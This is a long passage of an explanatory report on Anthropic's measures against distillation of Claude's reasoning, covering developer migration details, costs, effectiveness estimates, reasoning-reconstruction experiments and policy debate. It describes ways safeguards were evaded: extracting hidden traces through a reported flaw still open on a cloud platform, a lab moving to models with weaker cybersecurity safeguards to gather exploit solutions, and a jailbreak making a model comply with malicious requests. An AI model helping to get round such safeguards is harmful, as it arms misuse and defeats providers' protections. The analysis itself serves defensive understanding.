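After a later user message, the API no longer shows the note to Claude or charges for it. The program must still send the note unchanged because it remains part of the history. This is easy to get wrong if the weather assistant adds the current time to each question, because the old messages must keep their original times.

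Messages with tool results count as user messages here, so an agent that calls ten tools in a row has to append the reminder after each result for Claude to keep seeing it.

People also type new requests while an agent is working. On most models, the program can pass these requests on in a system message after the next tool result. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore such a message, because Anthropic trained them to distrust instructions that arrive with tool results. For these two models, the program should put the request after the tool result, in the same user message.

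Anthropic says that Fable and Mythos models from version 5 on, Opus 4.8 and later, Sonnet 5.5, and Haiku 5.5 accept system messages mid-conversation. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* also lists Sonnet 5, which Anthropic does not, so developers who use that model should first test whether it accepts them.

#### Tools

A program can often declare all its tools at the start and hide the ones Claude doesn't need yet by marking them `defer_loading: true`. If the weather assistant has a hidden forecast tool, it can offer the tool later with this message:

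```json
{
  "role": "system",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "tool_addition",
      "tool": {"type": "tool_reference", "name": "get_forecast"}
    }
  ]
}
```

A `tool_removal` block in the same form withdraws the tool. The tools list itself never changes, so the earlier thinking blocks stay valid.

If the program doesn't know a tool in advance, for example because the user connects a new database during the conversation, the `tool_addition` block can contain the tool's full definition. Sending another definition under the same name replaces the old one from that point on. At least one tool in the original list should be visible from the start, because otherwise the first tool defined in a message causes a complete cache miss. Programs have to declare Anthropic's computer use and browser use tools at the start rather than in a message.

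With another beta header, `mcp-client-2026-09-15`, the response includes the list of tools the API fetched from MCP servers. If the program sends this list back with the rest of the turn, later requests use it even if a server has since changed its tools.

#### Compaction

Anthropic thinks client-side compaction is probably the most common reason developers need to change their code. A typical program waits until a conversation is nearly too long, replaces the oldest turns with a summary and keeps the last few turns word for word. The thinking blocks in those last turns then fail because they follow a summary instead of the original text.

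OpenRouter notes that client-side compaction never causes a mismatch when the program sends only a summary and the user's new message. Such a request contains no old thinking blocks to check. A mismatch can occur when the program keeps recent turns or writes the summary in the background while the conversation continues.

Anthropic's on-demand compaction, available since 14 September, supports both of these. When a program sends a request with the `compaction` parameter, the API returns a signed block that summarises the messages so far. Later requests begin with that block in place of the old messages. The program can keep recent turns after the block, and the thinking in those turns can stay valid if the program meets Anthropic's conditions. Breaking one of these conditions causes the usual error.

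Developers who don't need to choose when the conversation is compacted can have the server do it at a set number of tokens. This never triggers the error, and neither does context editing, in which the server clears old material from what Claude sees. Context editing is a good replacement for code that shortens old tool results to save space.

#### Effort

The prefix check covers the system prompt, tools and messages, but not the effort setting. However, Anthropic advises developers to assume that any change to the top-level effort setting invalidates the whole prompt cache, which makes the next request more expensive.

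With per-message effort, the program appends a system message that has empty content and a new effort level, for example:

```json
{
  "role": "system",
  "content": [],
  "output_config": {"effort": "low"}
}
```

The new level applies to later turns and leaves the cache intact. If a program has turned off Claude's initial reasoning on Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, changing the level causes a 400 error.

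### Repairing a conversation that already fails

Correcting the code prevents new errors but doesn't rescue conversations that already contain an edit. There are two ways to continue them.

The simpler option is to set `prefix_mismatch_behavior` to "drop_block" for that conversation. The setting has to stay on for every later request, because the invalid blocks are still in the history. On Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the setting works only with adaptive thinking.

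The other option is to remove the block identified in the error and every thinking or redacted block after it, leaving Claude's answers and tool calls in place. The program must leave those blocks out from then on. This option needs no beta header and works with any thinking setting.

A product with many saved conversations could use the first method for old ones and leave new ones on "error", so that the old ones would keep working and new mistakes would still be visible.

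### What dropped blocks cost

The dropped blocks themselves are free. The expense comes from the prompt cache and from reasoning that Claude has to repeat.

With prompt caching turned on, Anthropic stores the text of a conversation, normally for five minutes, and charges much less to read it again. On Fable 5.2, storing a million tokens costs $10 and reading them back costs $0.20, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. The API can reuse the stored text only up to the first difference from the new request, so if a block is edited or dropped, it has to reprocess everything after that point, at fifty times the price of reading it.

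Suppose the program edits something at token 20,000 of a 100,000-token conversation. The remaining 80,000 tokens consist of 30,000 tokens of reasoning, all of which the API drops, and 50,000 tokens of messages and tool results. Suppose also that Claude writes 10,000 tokens of new reasoning to replace what it lost. This last number is a guess, because Anthropic says only that the increase in output can be significant.

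| | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged conversation, 100,000 tokens from the cache | $0.020 | $0.020 |
| Edited conversation, first 20,000 tokens from the cache | $0.004 | $0.004 |
| Next 50,000 tokens, stored again | $0.500 | $0.250 |
| 10,000 tokens of repeated reasoning | $0.400 | $0.200 |
| Total after the edit | $0.904 | $0.454 |

These figures leave out the user's new message and Claude's normal answer, which cost the same either way. In general, if p tokens come before the edit, v visible tokens come after it and Claude repeats r tokens of reasoning, the cost on Fable 5.2 in dollars is

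(0.20p + 10v + 40r) / 1,000,000

A single edit is affordable because the next request can read the newly stored text from the cache, provided nothing else changes. If a program makes a new edit at the same place on every request, the developer pays to store the text again each time. Over 50 requests to Fable 5.2 at this length, that could cost about $45, compared with $1 for an unchanged history.

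Most of this expense predates the new rules on preserved thinking. On an older Opus 5.5 account that doesn't enforce the check, the edited blocks would still reach Claude, but the API would store all 80,000 later tokens again, and the request would cost $0.404. Dropping the blocks raises that to $0.454. Developers who stop editing their history may therefore have lower bills.

Developers who don't use caching, by contrast, already pay the full input price for every token, which is $0.80 per request in the Fable 5.2 example. Dropping 30,000 tokens of reasoning saves them $0.24 in input, but repeating that reasoning still costs $0.40.

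### Moving between models, providers and accounts

#### Switching models and back

A program that switches models should send its complete history to each one, as in the earlier example with Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Some models don't accept system messages in the middle of a conversation, though, so the program has to leave those messages out of its requests to those models but keep them in the stored history. If the messages are still missing when the conversation returns to the first model, the history has changed and the check can fail.

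An old `thinking` setting can also cause an error when a conversation switches models. Before adaptive thinking, developers set `thinking` to "enabled" and gave Claude a fixed token budget for reasoning. Every model with preserved thinking rejects that setting, so developers who move a conversation to one of them must change it to "adaptive" or omit the field.

If another company's model takes a turn, the program should add that model's answer to the end of the conversation as ordinary text and tool calls. Claude's earlier thinking stays valid.

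#### Fallbacks

When a safety classifier refuses a request to Fable 5.2, the program can let another model answer, but Anthropic permits only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as replacements. The replacement doesn't have Fable 5.2's reasoning, so its first turn may be slower and more expensive.

Developers shouldn't strip the thinking blocks before such a retry. Doing so can cost them Anthropic's fallback credit, which requires the request body to be unchanged.

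#### OpenRouter and other gateways

In October, OpenRouter's *Claude Fable 5.1 Migration Guide* promised that edits which would fail on Anthropic's own API would succeed through OpenRouter. By late November, the guide instead warned that enforcement depends on the provider. Developers who relied on the earlier promise should check their code.

OpenRouter passes the error on to the developer and doesn't drop blocks unless the developer requests it. It attaches the beta headers for self-clearing messages, per-message effort and progress updates, and sends requests that use these features only to providers that support them. Most of these controls work only through its interface modelled on Anthropic's Messages API, although OpenRouter also translates effort changes from its other interfaces.

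The October guide's example of a self-clearing message is best avoided because it puts the message between Claude's answer and the user's next question, where Anthropic's rules forbid it.

Other gateways may also handle appended system messages badly. LiteLLM, which also connects programs to many models, described an incident where these messages disrupted caching on Amazon Bedrock. One of Bedrock's two interfaces for Claude accepts system instructions only in a field at the top of the request. If a gateway moves an appended message there, it changes the start of the conversation, and the thinking blocks would probably fail the prefix check too. Developers who use a gateway should inspect the request that reaches Anthropic or Bedrock.

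#### Changing accounts

Account binding causes no error when a company moves conversations to an unlinked account, so the company might notice only that the first responses are slow and use more tokens. If it has to replay stored conversations, for example to test a new prompt, it should use the account that produced them or a linked one.

### Removing a secret from the history

Editing the conversation history is right in only a few cases. One is deleting a password that a user pasted in, provided that the developer also removes every thinking block after the first place the password appeared.

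Developers still have to delete the failed blocks from their stored copy, even with the prefix check. On an older account where the API doesn't enforce the check, the blocks still reach Claude, possibly with the password inside. With "drop_block", Claude doesn't see them, but they remain in the stored copy. Deleting them solves both problems, but Claude then has to continue without the reasoning, and the next request will cost more, as in the example above.

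The same procedure applies to text that an attacker has planted in the conversation.

### Other changes in the same migration

Developers who move to the newest models will meet several other incompatibilities. Anthropic's migration guides don't present these as measures against distillation.

The most disruptive change is probably the end of forced tool use. With earlier models, a program could set `tool_choice` to "tool" to make Claude call a particular tool, or to "any" to make it call at least one. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models since 5.1 reject both values. OpenRouter explains that a forced call makes the model skip its thinking and work out the problem inside the tool's input.

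Programs should now leave `tool_choice` at "auto" and name the tool in the instructions. Setting `strict: true` on the tool ensures the input has the right format. Programs that forced a call only to get data in a fixed format can use Anthropic's JSON output feature instead. Neither feature works on Fable 5.2 for organisations that manage their own encryption keys, so their developers have to validate the data themselves.

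Other changes depend on which model the program used before:

- On Opus 4.8, thinking was off by default. Fable 5.2 always thinks, and a thinking block may come before the answer. Code that assumes the first block is the answer will break, and a low limit on output tokens may leave no room for one.
- Opus 5 returned its comments between tool calls as ordinary text. Fable 5.2 returns them as progress updates in thinking blocks, which are empty unless the developer changes the display setting.
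- Opus 5.5 uses medium effort by default and Fable 5.2 uses high, so the same request can cost more even before the difference in price.
- Fable 5.2 rejects an older version of Anthropic's computer use tool everywhere except on Amazon Bedrock.
- The advisor tool lets one Claude model consult another during a task. Fable 5.2 accepts only itself or Mythos 5.2 as the advisor, and the advice comes back encrypted. Changing the advisor also changes the tools list, so it should wait for a new conversation.
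- Fable 5.2 requires Anthropic to retain data for 30 days. Organisations with an agreement for zero retention have to change the setting for at least one workspace or contact Anthropic first.

### Symptoms, causes and fixes

| Symptom | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| 400 error: block "bound to a different conversation" | Something before the thinking block changed | Set "drop_block" or remove the named block and all later thinking, then correct the code |
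| The same error in an old conversation after the code is correct | The stored history still contains the edit | Repair that conversation by either method |
| 400 error: invalid signature, with no mention of a conversation | The program cut off, altered or emptied the signature | Store and return the block exactly as received |
| 400 error: thinking blocks "cannot be modified" | Returned blocks differ from the originals, perhaps in an earlier turn than the error suggests | Return every assistant turn unchanged |
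| 400 error about `tool_choice` | The program forces a tool call | Use "auto" and name the tool in the instructions |
| 400 error after adding a system message | Wrong position, or the model doesn't accept such messages | Put it after a user message, or omit it for that model only |
| 400 error: `clear_at` not permitted as an extra input | Missing beta header | Add the header for self-clearing messages |
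| 400 error when setting `block_binding` on Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 | Thinking isn't set to "adaptive" | Use adaptive thinking, or remove the invalid blocks |
| No error, but `prefix_binding_mismatch` in the log | "drop_block" is hiding an edit | Replace the edit with an addition at the end |
| `model_binding_mismatch` after a switch | The new model can't read the old reasoning | Nothing, but keep the blocks in the history |
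| Slow, expensive first response after changing accounts | The accounts aren't linked | Use the original account or a linked one |
| Reads from the cache suddenly fall to zero | A change to effort, thinking settings or early history | Keep settings constant and use per-message effort |
| An edit works on some OpenRouter requests and fails on others | Providers differ in whether they enforce the check | Stop editing the history, whichever provider answers |

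## How well the measures work

The main evidence that the restrictions work is a single estimate from Anthropic that the amount of data distillers harvest has fallen by around 90 to 99%. Distillers would still get ten times as much data at the low end of that range as at the high end. If they used to extract a billion reasoning tokens in some period, a 90% cut would leave them 100 million and a 99% cut would leave them 10 million.

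### What Anthropic counted

The figure comes from Anthropic's own estimates of how many reasoning tokens distillers extracted on its platform, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). Nobody outside the company had checked it when the article came out on 13 October.

Anthropic's post uses the word "data", but the sentence Reuters quotes is about the number of reasoning tokens. Distillers also collect answers, logs of tool calls and grades for their own models' work. A campaign like MiniMax's, which doesn't seem to have targeted hidden reasoning, could continue at full volume without affecting a count of reasoning tokens.

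When the post appeared, preserved thinking had been in force for only six weeks, on a few models and mostly for new accounts. Over the summer and autumn, Anthropic also closed the weakness that Panfilov and colleagues had reported, banned accounts and began charging for blocked requests. The estimate covers the combined effect of these measures, so it can't show how much any one of them contributed. It also depends on the starting point. If distillers were using the old weakness heavily in the "before" period, closing it could account for much of the fall.

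In one respect the estimate is out of date in Anthropic's favour, because on the newest models the prefix check now covers every account.

Radar Digital also reports Anthropic's admission that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the full set of protections, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last. Because Anthropic hasn't faced such an attempt, the estimate mostly shows how badly the old methods now work. A well-funded laboratory might need months to develop new ones.

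### Extraction that Anthropic doesn't see

Anthropic can only count the extraction it recognises, or extrapolate from that count. Recognising extraction can be hard, as the resellers' mixed traffic in the February campaigns shows.

Suppose a share u of the original extraction went unnoticed and the measures did nothing to reduce it. If Anthropic reports a cut of c, the real cut is

c(1 − u)

| Share of extraction unnoticed | Real cut if Anthropic reports 90% | Real cut if Anthropic reports 99% |
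|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 81% | 89% |
| 30% | 63% | 69% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% |

This is probably too pessimistic for preserved thinking. The prefix check applies to every request it covers, whether or not Anthropic suspects the sender, so it should also reduce extraction that Anthropic hasn't noticed. The formula fits bans better, because Anthropic can only ban accounts it has identified.

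The error can also grow after the measures start. Suppose distillers extracted a billion tokens beforehand and Anthropic detected all of them. Afterwards, they extract 10 million tokens by methods that Anthropic recognises and 200 million by a new method that it doesn't. Anthropic would report a cut of 99%, but the real cut would be 79%, because this kind of count treats distillers who evade detection as if they had stopped.

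### What 1% of a large harvest is worth

Even if the estimate is right, the remaining tokens may be useful. The number of reasoning traces they make up depends on how long each trace is. The median trace from Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 175 tokens long on the mathematics questions that Javaheri and colleagues used. Traces from DeepSeek's R1 averaged about 6,130 tokens on the mixed questions in Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. The last row below is an assumption about long programming tasks.

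| Typical trace | Traces in a billion tokens | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 tokens | 5,700,000 | 570,000 | 57,000 |
| 6,130 tokens | 163,000 | 16,300 | 1,630 |
| 100,000 tokens | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The s1 project needed only 1,000 traces, so in the middle row, a distiller could repeat it with the traces left after a 99% cut. This somewhat overstates what the distiller could do, because the s1 team selected its traces from a much larger pool.

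Other projects need far more reasoning data. DeepSeek trained its compact models on roughly 600,000 reasoning examples. At 6,130 tokens each, these would total about 3.7 billion tokens, or about 370 times as much as a 10-million-token collection. For long programming tasks, a hundred traces would cover very little of what a programmer does. The cut therefore hurts distillers most on long tasks, where they have the most to gain from Claude, and least on short problems.

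Distillers also keep the traces they have already collected. If a measure cuts extraction to a tenth of its old rate, they can still collect in ten months what used to take one. But by then the traces may come from an outdated model, and MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that distillers care about using the latest one.

### Rebuilding reasoning from summaries

A distiller may not need the hidden reasoning traces. In September, Javaheri and colleagues tested whether a weak model could write usable reasoning from the summaries and answers that any customer can get.

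The researchers first used open models so that they had the full traces for comparison. The teacher was Qwen2.5-14B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from a different family, as a rival's model would be. One model summarised the teacher's reasoning on about 8,000 mathematics questions, and another, no larger than the student, expanded the summaries into full solutions. The researchers trained one copy of the student on the original traces and another on the rebuilt ones, then trained both with reinforcement learning.

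The three tests were GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, and the harder Minerva Math and MATH500. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Student's training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Rebuilt traces | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
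| Rebuilt traces, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| Full traces, after a second round of both | 48.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 |
| Rebuilt traces, after a second round of both | 49.0 | 23.5 | 20.6 |

Immediately after distillation, the student trained on full traces scored higher on every test than the one trained on rebuilt traces. After reinforcement learning, the two scored about the same on the harder tests. On those tests, full traces added an average of about 5.5 points over reinforcement learning alone, and rebuilt traces added about 5.7.

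On GSM8K, however, the student trained on rebuilt traces scored 12 points below the one trained on full traces, and lower than it would have without distillation. The researchers focus mainly on the harder tests because, they say, distillers want help with difficult problems. They suspect that the training questions covered easy problems poorly. A second round of training on harder questions closed the GSM8K gap but opened a gap of about 2 points on the other two tests. Rebuilt traces were therefore about as good as full traces on the harder tests after one round, but saying so of the whole experiment would slightly overstate the result.

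The same method worked on summaries from three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. The researchers also obtained full traces from Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. A student model trained on Sonnet 4.6's full traces scored 22.8% on Minerva Math and 18.6% on MATH500 after reinforcement learning, and the student trained on rebuilt traces performed similarly.

In a further run, the weak model wrote solutions without seeing any summaries. Training on those solutions brought no gain after reinforcement learning, so the useful information must have come from the teacher. In another run, training directly on the summaries brought no lasting gain either. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech had already found in March that answers and short summaries can transfer reasoning ability. One student model scored 52.4% on MATH500 after training on traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's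 output, compared with 16.4% after training on the output itself.

### Do small students predict large ones?

In Anthropic's own comparison, a student scored 80.4% on a programming test when trained on full traces and 71.8% when trained on summaries. That student reportedly learned from the summaries themselves, while the Llama student learned from reasoning that another model had rebuilt from summaries, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. A distiller who rebuilt the reasoning from Opus 4.8's summaries might lose less than 8.6 points.

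It might still lose a lot, because the mathematics experiment favoured rebuilding. When a trace is only 175 tokens long, a summary can contain nearly the whole solution, and the final answer often repeats the working. In the earlier example, with a 12,000-token trace and a 400-token summary, the weak model would have to invent most of the steps, including the failed attempts and the reasons for dropping them.

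The student model may also have been too weak to benefit from better data, since it solved only about a fifth of the harder problems. A stronger model might learn things from full traces that a 3-billion-parameter model can't, and the gap that opened in the second round is a small hint of this. MATH500 also has only 500 questions, so at these scores a difference of up to about 5 points could be chance. A gap as large as Anthropic's would probably show up, but one half that size could easily go undetected.

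The result also depends heavily on one student model. With Qwen2.5 students, the final scores were the same whether the researchers used full traces, rebuilt traces or no distillation. Two other small models, from the Gemma and Falcon families, performed too poorly to be informative.

The researchers have reasonable arguments. A summary gives a student model the same information whatever its size. Large laboratories combine distillation with reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek went through three cycles of both when it built R1. On long programming tasks, a distiller also sees intermediate messages and tool calls, which could help fill the gaps in a summary.

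OpenAI's November experiment is closer to the commercial case. In it, students trained on full traces kept a clear lead after reinforcement learning when they could reason at length, but the experiment didn't test rebuilt traces. Together, these results most likely mean that rebuilding recovers most of the value of full traces on short problems and an unknown part of it on long ones.

### Spoiling the output as training data

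Summaries withhold information, but a provider can also alter the output so that training on it harms a student model. The best-known version is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. A language model normally picks each token according to its probabilities. Antidistillation sampling shifts the choice towards tokens that should make a student worse, using a small stand-in model to estimate the damage. The provider can adjust the strength of the shift.

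Javaheri and colleagues tried this on two student models. The scores are averages over the same three mathematics tests, and the teacher's drop in accuracy is relative to its normal level.

| Strength | Teacher's loss | Qwen2.5-0.5B after distillation | Then reinforcement learning | Llama-3.2-3B after distillation | Then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
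| Low | 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Mild | 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| High | 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | Not tested | Not tested |

With the Qwen student, reinforcement learning erased the effect of low and mild spoiling. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the student scored 40.3 with reinforcement learning alone and distillation from clean traces had added only 0.3 points, so spoiling had little benefit to remove.

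The results for the Llama student were different. It scored 24.3 with reinforcement learning alone, 27.9 with clean traces and 22.3 with traces that had low spoiling. The defence worked in this case, although the researchers point out that this may only be because the student had a worse teacher.

The main objection to using antidistillation sampling on a commercial model is that it makes the teacher model less accurate. If Claude normally solved 80 of a customer's 100 tasks, a 10% relative drop in accuracy would reduce that to 72. Because Anthropic often can't tell a distiller from a customer, it would have to give everyone the worse answers. Leaving steps out of answers has the same drawback, since a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a distiller who wants to train on it. In February, Anthropic said it wanted safeguards that make outputs less useful for distillation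 "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers", which antidistillation sampling does not yet achieve.

### Testing against a distiller who adapts

Antidistillation sampling is also the test case in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, a June 2026 paper from ETH Zurich by Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues. They warn that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies the attacker. The paper describes an attacker by how many requests they can make, how many different questions they have, and what the API lets them send and see.

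The original evaluation assumed that the distiller asks each question once and trains on the unedited response. In that case, the defence cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. Libon and colleagues kept the models and the 5,231 school mathematics questions but made the distiller slightly more capable. Removing obvious repetition from the collected text restored much of the student's lost accuracy. Doubling the number of requests restored almost all of it at the defence's weaker settings. Controlling the first word of each response helped at the stronger settings too, but Anthropic no longer offers that option on recent Claude models.

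One of their comparisons also shows why spoiling answers is a poor tradeoff. A legitimate customer who gets a wrong answer will ask again. The researchers gave the distiller only as many requests as such a customer would need to get a correct answer, and at the stronger settings the distiller still recovered almost completely. The provider therefore couldn't limit requests enough to stop the distiller without also stopping customers from getting correct answers.

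These results don't carry over directly to preserved thinking, because cleaning up text or asking more often doesn't help with a block that the server rejects. But the warning about evaluation does apply to the 90 to 99% estimate, which describes the distillers active in early autumn, with the budgets and methods they had then. Libon and colleagues recommend basing the assumed budget on what an attacker could afford, given the cost of training a comparable model another way. For a large laboratory, that is a lot of money. They also recommend retesting a defence whenever the API changes, and Claude's has changed several times since October.

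### Moving to less protected models

Anthropic's estimate covers only its own platform. If a distiller switches from Claude to another company's model, the estimate improves even though the distiller may collect as much reasoning as before.

Some distillers already had access to several companies' models, so they can clearly move from one to another. Some of Anthropic's industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have linked campaigns to Moonshot. These events came before preserved thinking, so they don't show that Anthropic's measures drove distillers to other companies.

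Distillers can also stay with Claude and use a model without preserved thinking, or an older account where Anthropic doesn't enforce the prefix check. The classifier covers some of these gaps, and the reasoning distillers get from an older model is less valuable.

Cloud platforms are another possible gap, because a fix on a company's own API evidently doesn't always reach every platform that sells the model at the same time. Javaheri and colleagues could still get full traces from Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini through Microsoft's cloud, using a variant of the method that Panfilov and colleagues had reported. More than 99% of the traces matched the length the provider billed, which suggests that they were complete. Google's models were no longer vulnerable by then. The researchers reported the gap to Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft before submitting their paper.

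Some distillers may switch to other data, such as Claude's answers or its grading of another model's work. Anthropic can block requests on whole subjects, and Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards reportedly stopped a rival from collecting training data in that field. But blocking a subject withholds the answers as well as the reasoning, so it is practical only for a few sensitive subjects.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

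Outside researchers have confirmed part of the improvement. Panfilov and colleagues' method has stopped working since they reported it, which is good evidence about that method but little evidence about others. Even this fix was incomplete for a time because of the gap on Microsoft's cloud.

In OpenAI's internal tests of its own measures, the success rate of extraction attacks fell from 54% to 0.2%, according to a Japanese news report in November. Such tests have an advantage over Anthropic's estimate because the testers know about every attack, but the tests include only the attacks they thought of.

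A stronger test would give outside specialists permission to attack the current Claude models on every platform that sells them, and time to change their methods when one fails. Anthropic once ran a similar test of its safeguards against weapons misuse. Testing the current models this way would show what a persistent distiller could get, which six weeks of traffic could not show.

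## Anthropic's reasons for the restriction and the objections to it

Anthropic argues that distillers release models nearly as capable as the best American ones, but without comparable safeguards. It also argues that distillation helps overseas laboratories, mainly Chinese ones, keep pace with American companies. Critics object that the restriction also protects Anthropic's business, and that part of the burden falls on customers and outside researchers.

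### Capabilities without safeguards

To prevent misuse, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain requests and also uses protections outside the model, such as classifiers and account checks. A distiller who trains a student model on Claude's solutions to programming problems copies neither kind of protection. The classifiers run on Anthropic's servers, and the student learns to refuse only if its training data contains refusals, which a distiller has little reason to keep.

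In February, Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the original model's safeguards and that foreign laboratories could pass the capabilities on to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies. It said the risk was greater if a laboratory published the model for anyone to download, because no government could then control its spread. By October, Anthropic had gone further, saying that companies had released such models without adequate safeguards and that people could use them to do serious harm in biology and cybersecurity.

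Restricting reasoning on every subject, not only dangerous ones, needs a further argument. Anthropic says in its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. The report gives no figures for this, but in OpenAI's November experiment, a student model trained on defensive tasks got better at exploiting weaknesses, which gives the claim some support.

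In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. That result is over a year old and doesn't show that distillation was the cause. A laboratory can choose whether to include safeguards both in a distilled model and in one it developed entirely by itself. The safety argument therefore depends on how much capability distillation adds.

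### Keeping pace with American companies

The second claim relates to Anthropic's support for American export controls on advanced chips. If Chinese laboratories advance quickly despite the controls, people may conclude that the controls don't work. Anthropic argues that this conclusion is wrong because much of the progress comes from distilling American models. It also argues that chip controls limit distillation, because distilling at scale takes many chips.

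This argument is hard to test without knowing how much distillation contributes to Chinese laboratories' progress. Supporters of the controls can say the controls work if the laboratories fall behind, and can blame distillation if the laboratories keep up.

The amount of distillation that Anthropic reports has certainly grown. In February it counted 16 million exchanges from three laboratories. In September it accused seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five:

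| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the laboratory did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected reasoning from Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Secretly answered some customers with Claude, saved exchanges and extracted reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did much the same as Moonshot |
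| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Cleaned extracted reasoning and graded answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |

The periods differ too much to rank the totals, and an exchange may contain a complete reasoning trace or only a grade. Most of these exchanges may have been useless for training, but Alibaba's total alone is more than nine times the figure for all three laboratories in February.

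The September report also raises a privacy concern. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers thought they were using those companies' models, but some of their requests went to Claude. One relayed conversation exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Hiding Claude's reasoning doesn't prevent this relaying, though it makes the saved exchanges less valuable.

### The Zhipu case

Anthropic's main example in October was Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. According to the September report, Zhipu used 273 fraudulent accounts to collect reasoning traces from Opus 4.8. It then sent the traces back through Claude to clean them up for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 of these cleaning exchanges over ten days in June.

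Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu also ran a distillation campaign for cybersecurity skills. Its researchers turned public lists of software vulnerabilities into practice challenges and first tried to get solutions from Fable. When Fable's safeguards made this too difficult, they switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The other company's model provided most of the solutions, and Claude mainly graded them.

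Anthropic supports some parts of this account better than others:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The exchanges took place | Anthropic counted them on its own platform but hasn't published the records |
| Zhipu was responsible | Anthropic attributes the campaign with "high confidence" |
| Zhipu trained models on the results | Anthropic calls this likely |
| GLM 5.3 gained cyber skills from distillation | Anthropic gives no measurement of the gain |
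| GLM 5.3 has inadequate safeguards | The case study includes no test of them |

In October, Anthropic stated without qualification that Zhipu had distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. The September account supports the claim that Zhipu tried to do this, and makes it plausible that Zhipu succeeded.

The case is also a poor example to use in support of restricting reasoning in particular. Grading another model's answers doesn't require Claude's hidden trace, so preserved thinking would not have stopped Claude's part in the cyber campaign. Fable's restrictions on cybersecurity requests were the safeguards that hindered Zhipu. The earlier collection of traces from Opus 4.8 is a much better example of what preserved thinking is meant to prevent.

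Zhipu's switch to weaker targets supports another of Anthropic's arguments, that distillers will move to whichever model has the weakest protection. 许 reports that Anthropic published its methods partly for this reason, to persuade other developers and platforms to adopt similar ones.

### The September advisory and the Chinese defence

On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The advisory gives the accusation official weight, but it may not be fully independent evidence, because the agencies may have relied partly on technical information about distillation that Anthropic shares with the authorities.

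Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November. They have a point, since distillation isn't in itself illegal, and Anthropic calls it legitimate and distils its own models. But this defence doesn't address the fake identities and stolen credit cards that Anthropic says gave the laboratories access to Claude.

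People who accept that the campaigns happened still disagree about how much they mattered. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that distillation was "far from the only factor" in their progress.

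*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions. If Chinese laboratories would have reached the same capabilities a few months later anyway, the restrictions only delay them by a few months. That delay may still be worthwhile, but it is a weaker reason to impose permanent burdens on everyone else.

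### Does the restriction protect a commercial lead?

Anthropic sells access to Claude, and a cheaper model with similar abilities takes customers from it, so the restriction would make commercial sense even if distilled models posed no danger. In June, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in the Interconnects newsletter that Anthropic's actions suggested an intention to "protect, or entrench" its lead. He had little sympathy for companies like Anthropic if Chinese laboratories were simply paying for Claude and using its normal output, even if this violated the terms of service.

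Anthropic replies that the restriction costs it money. 许 reports that the company has given up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. Defences are also expensive, so it is easier for an AI company to do nothing.

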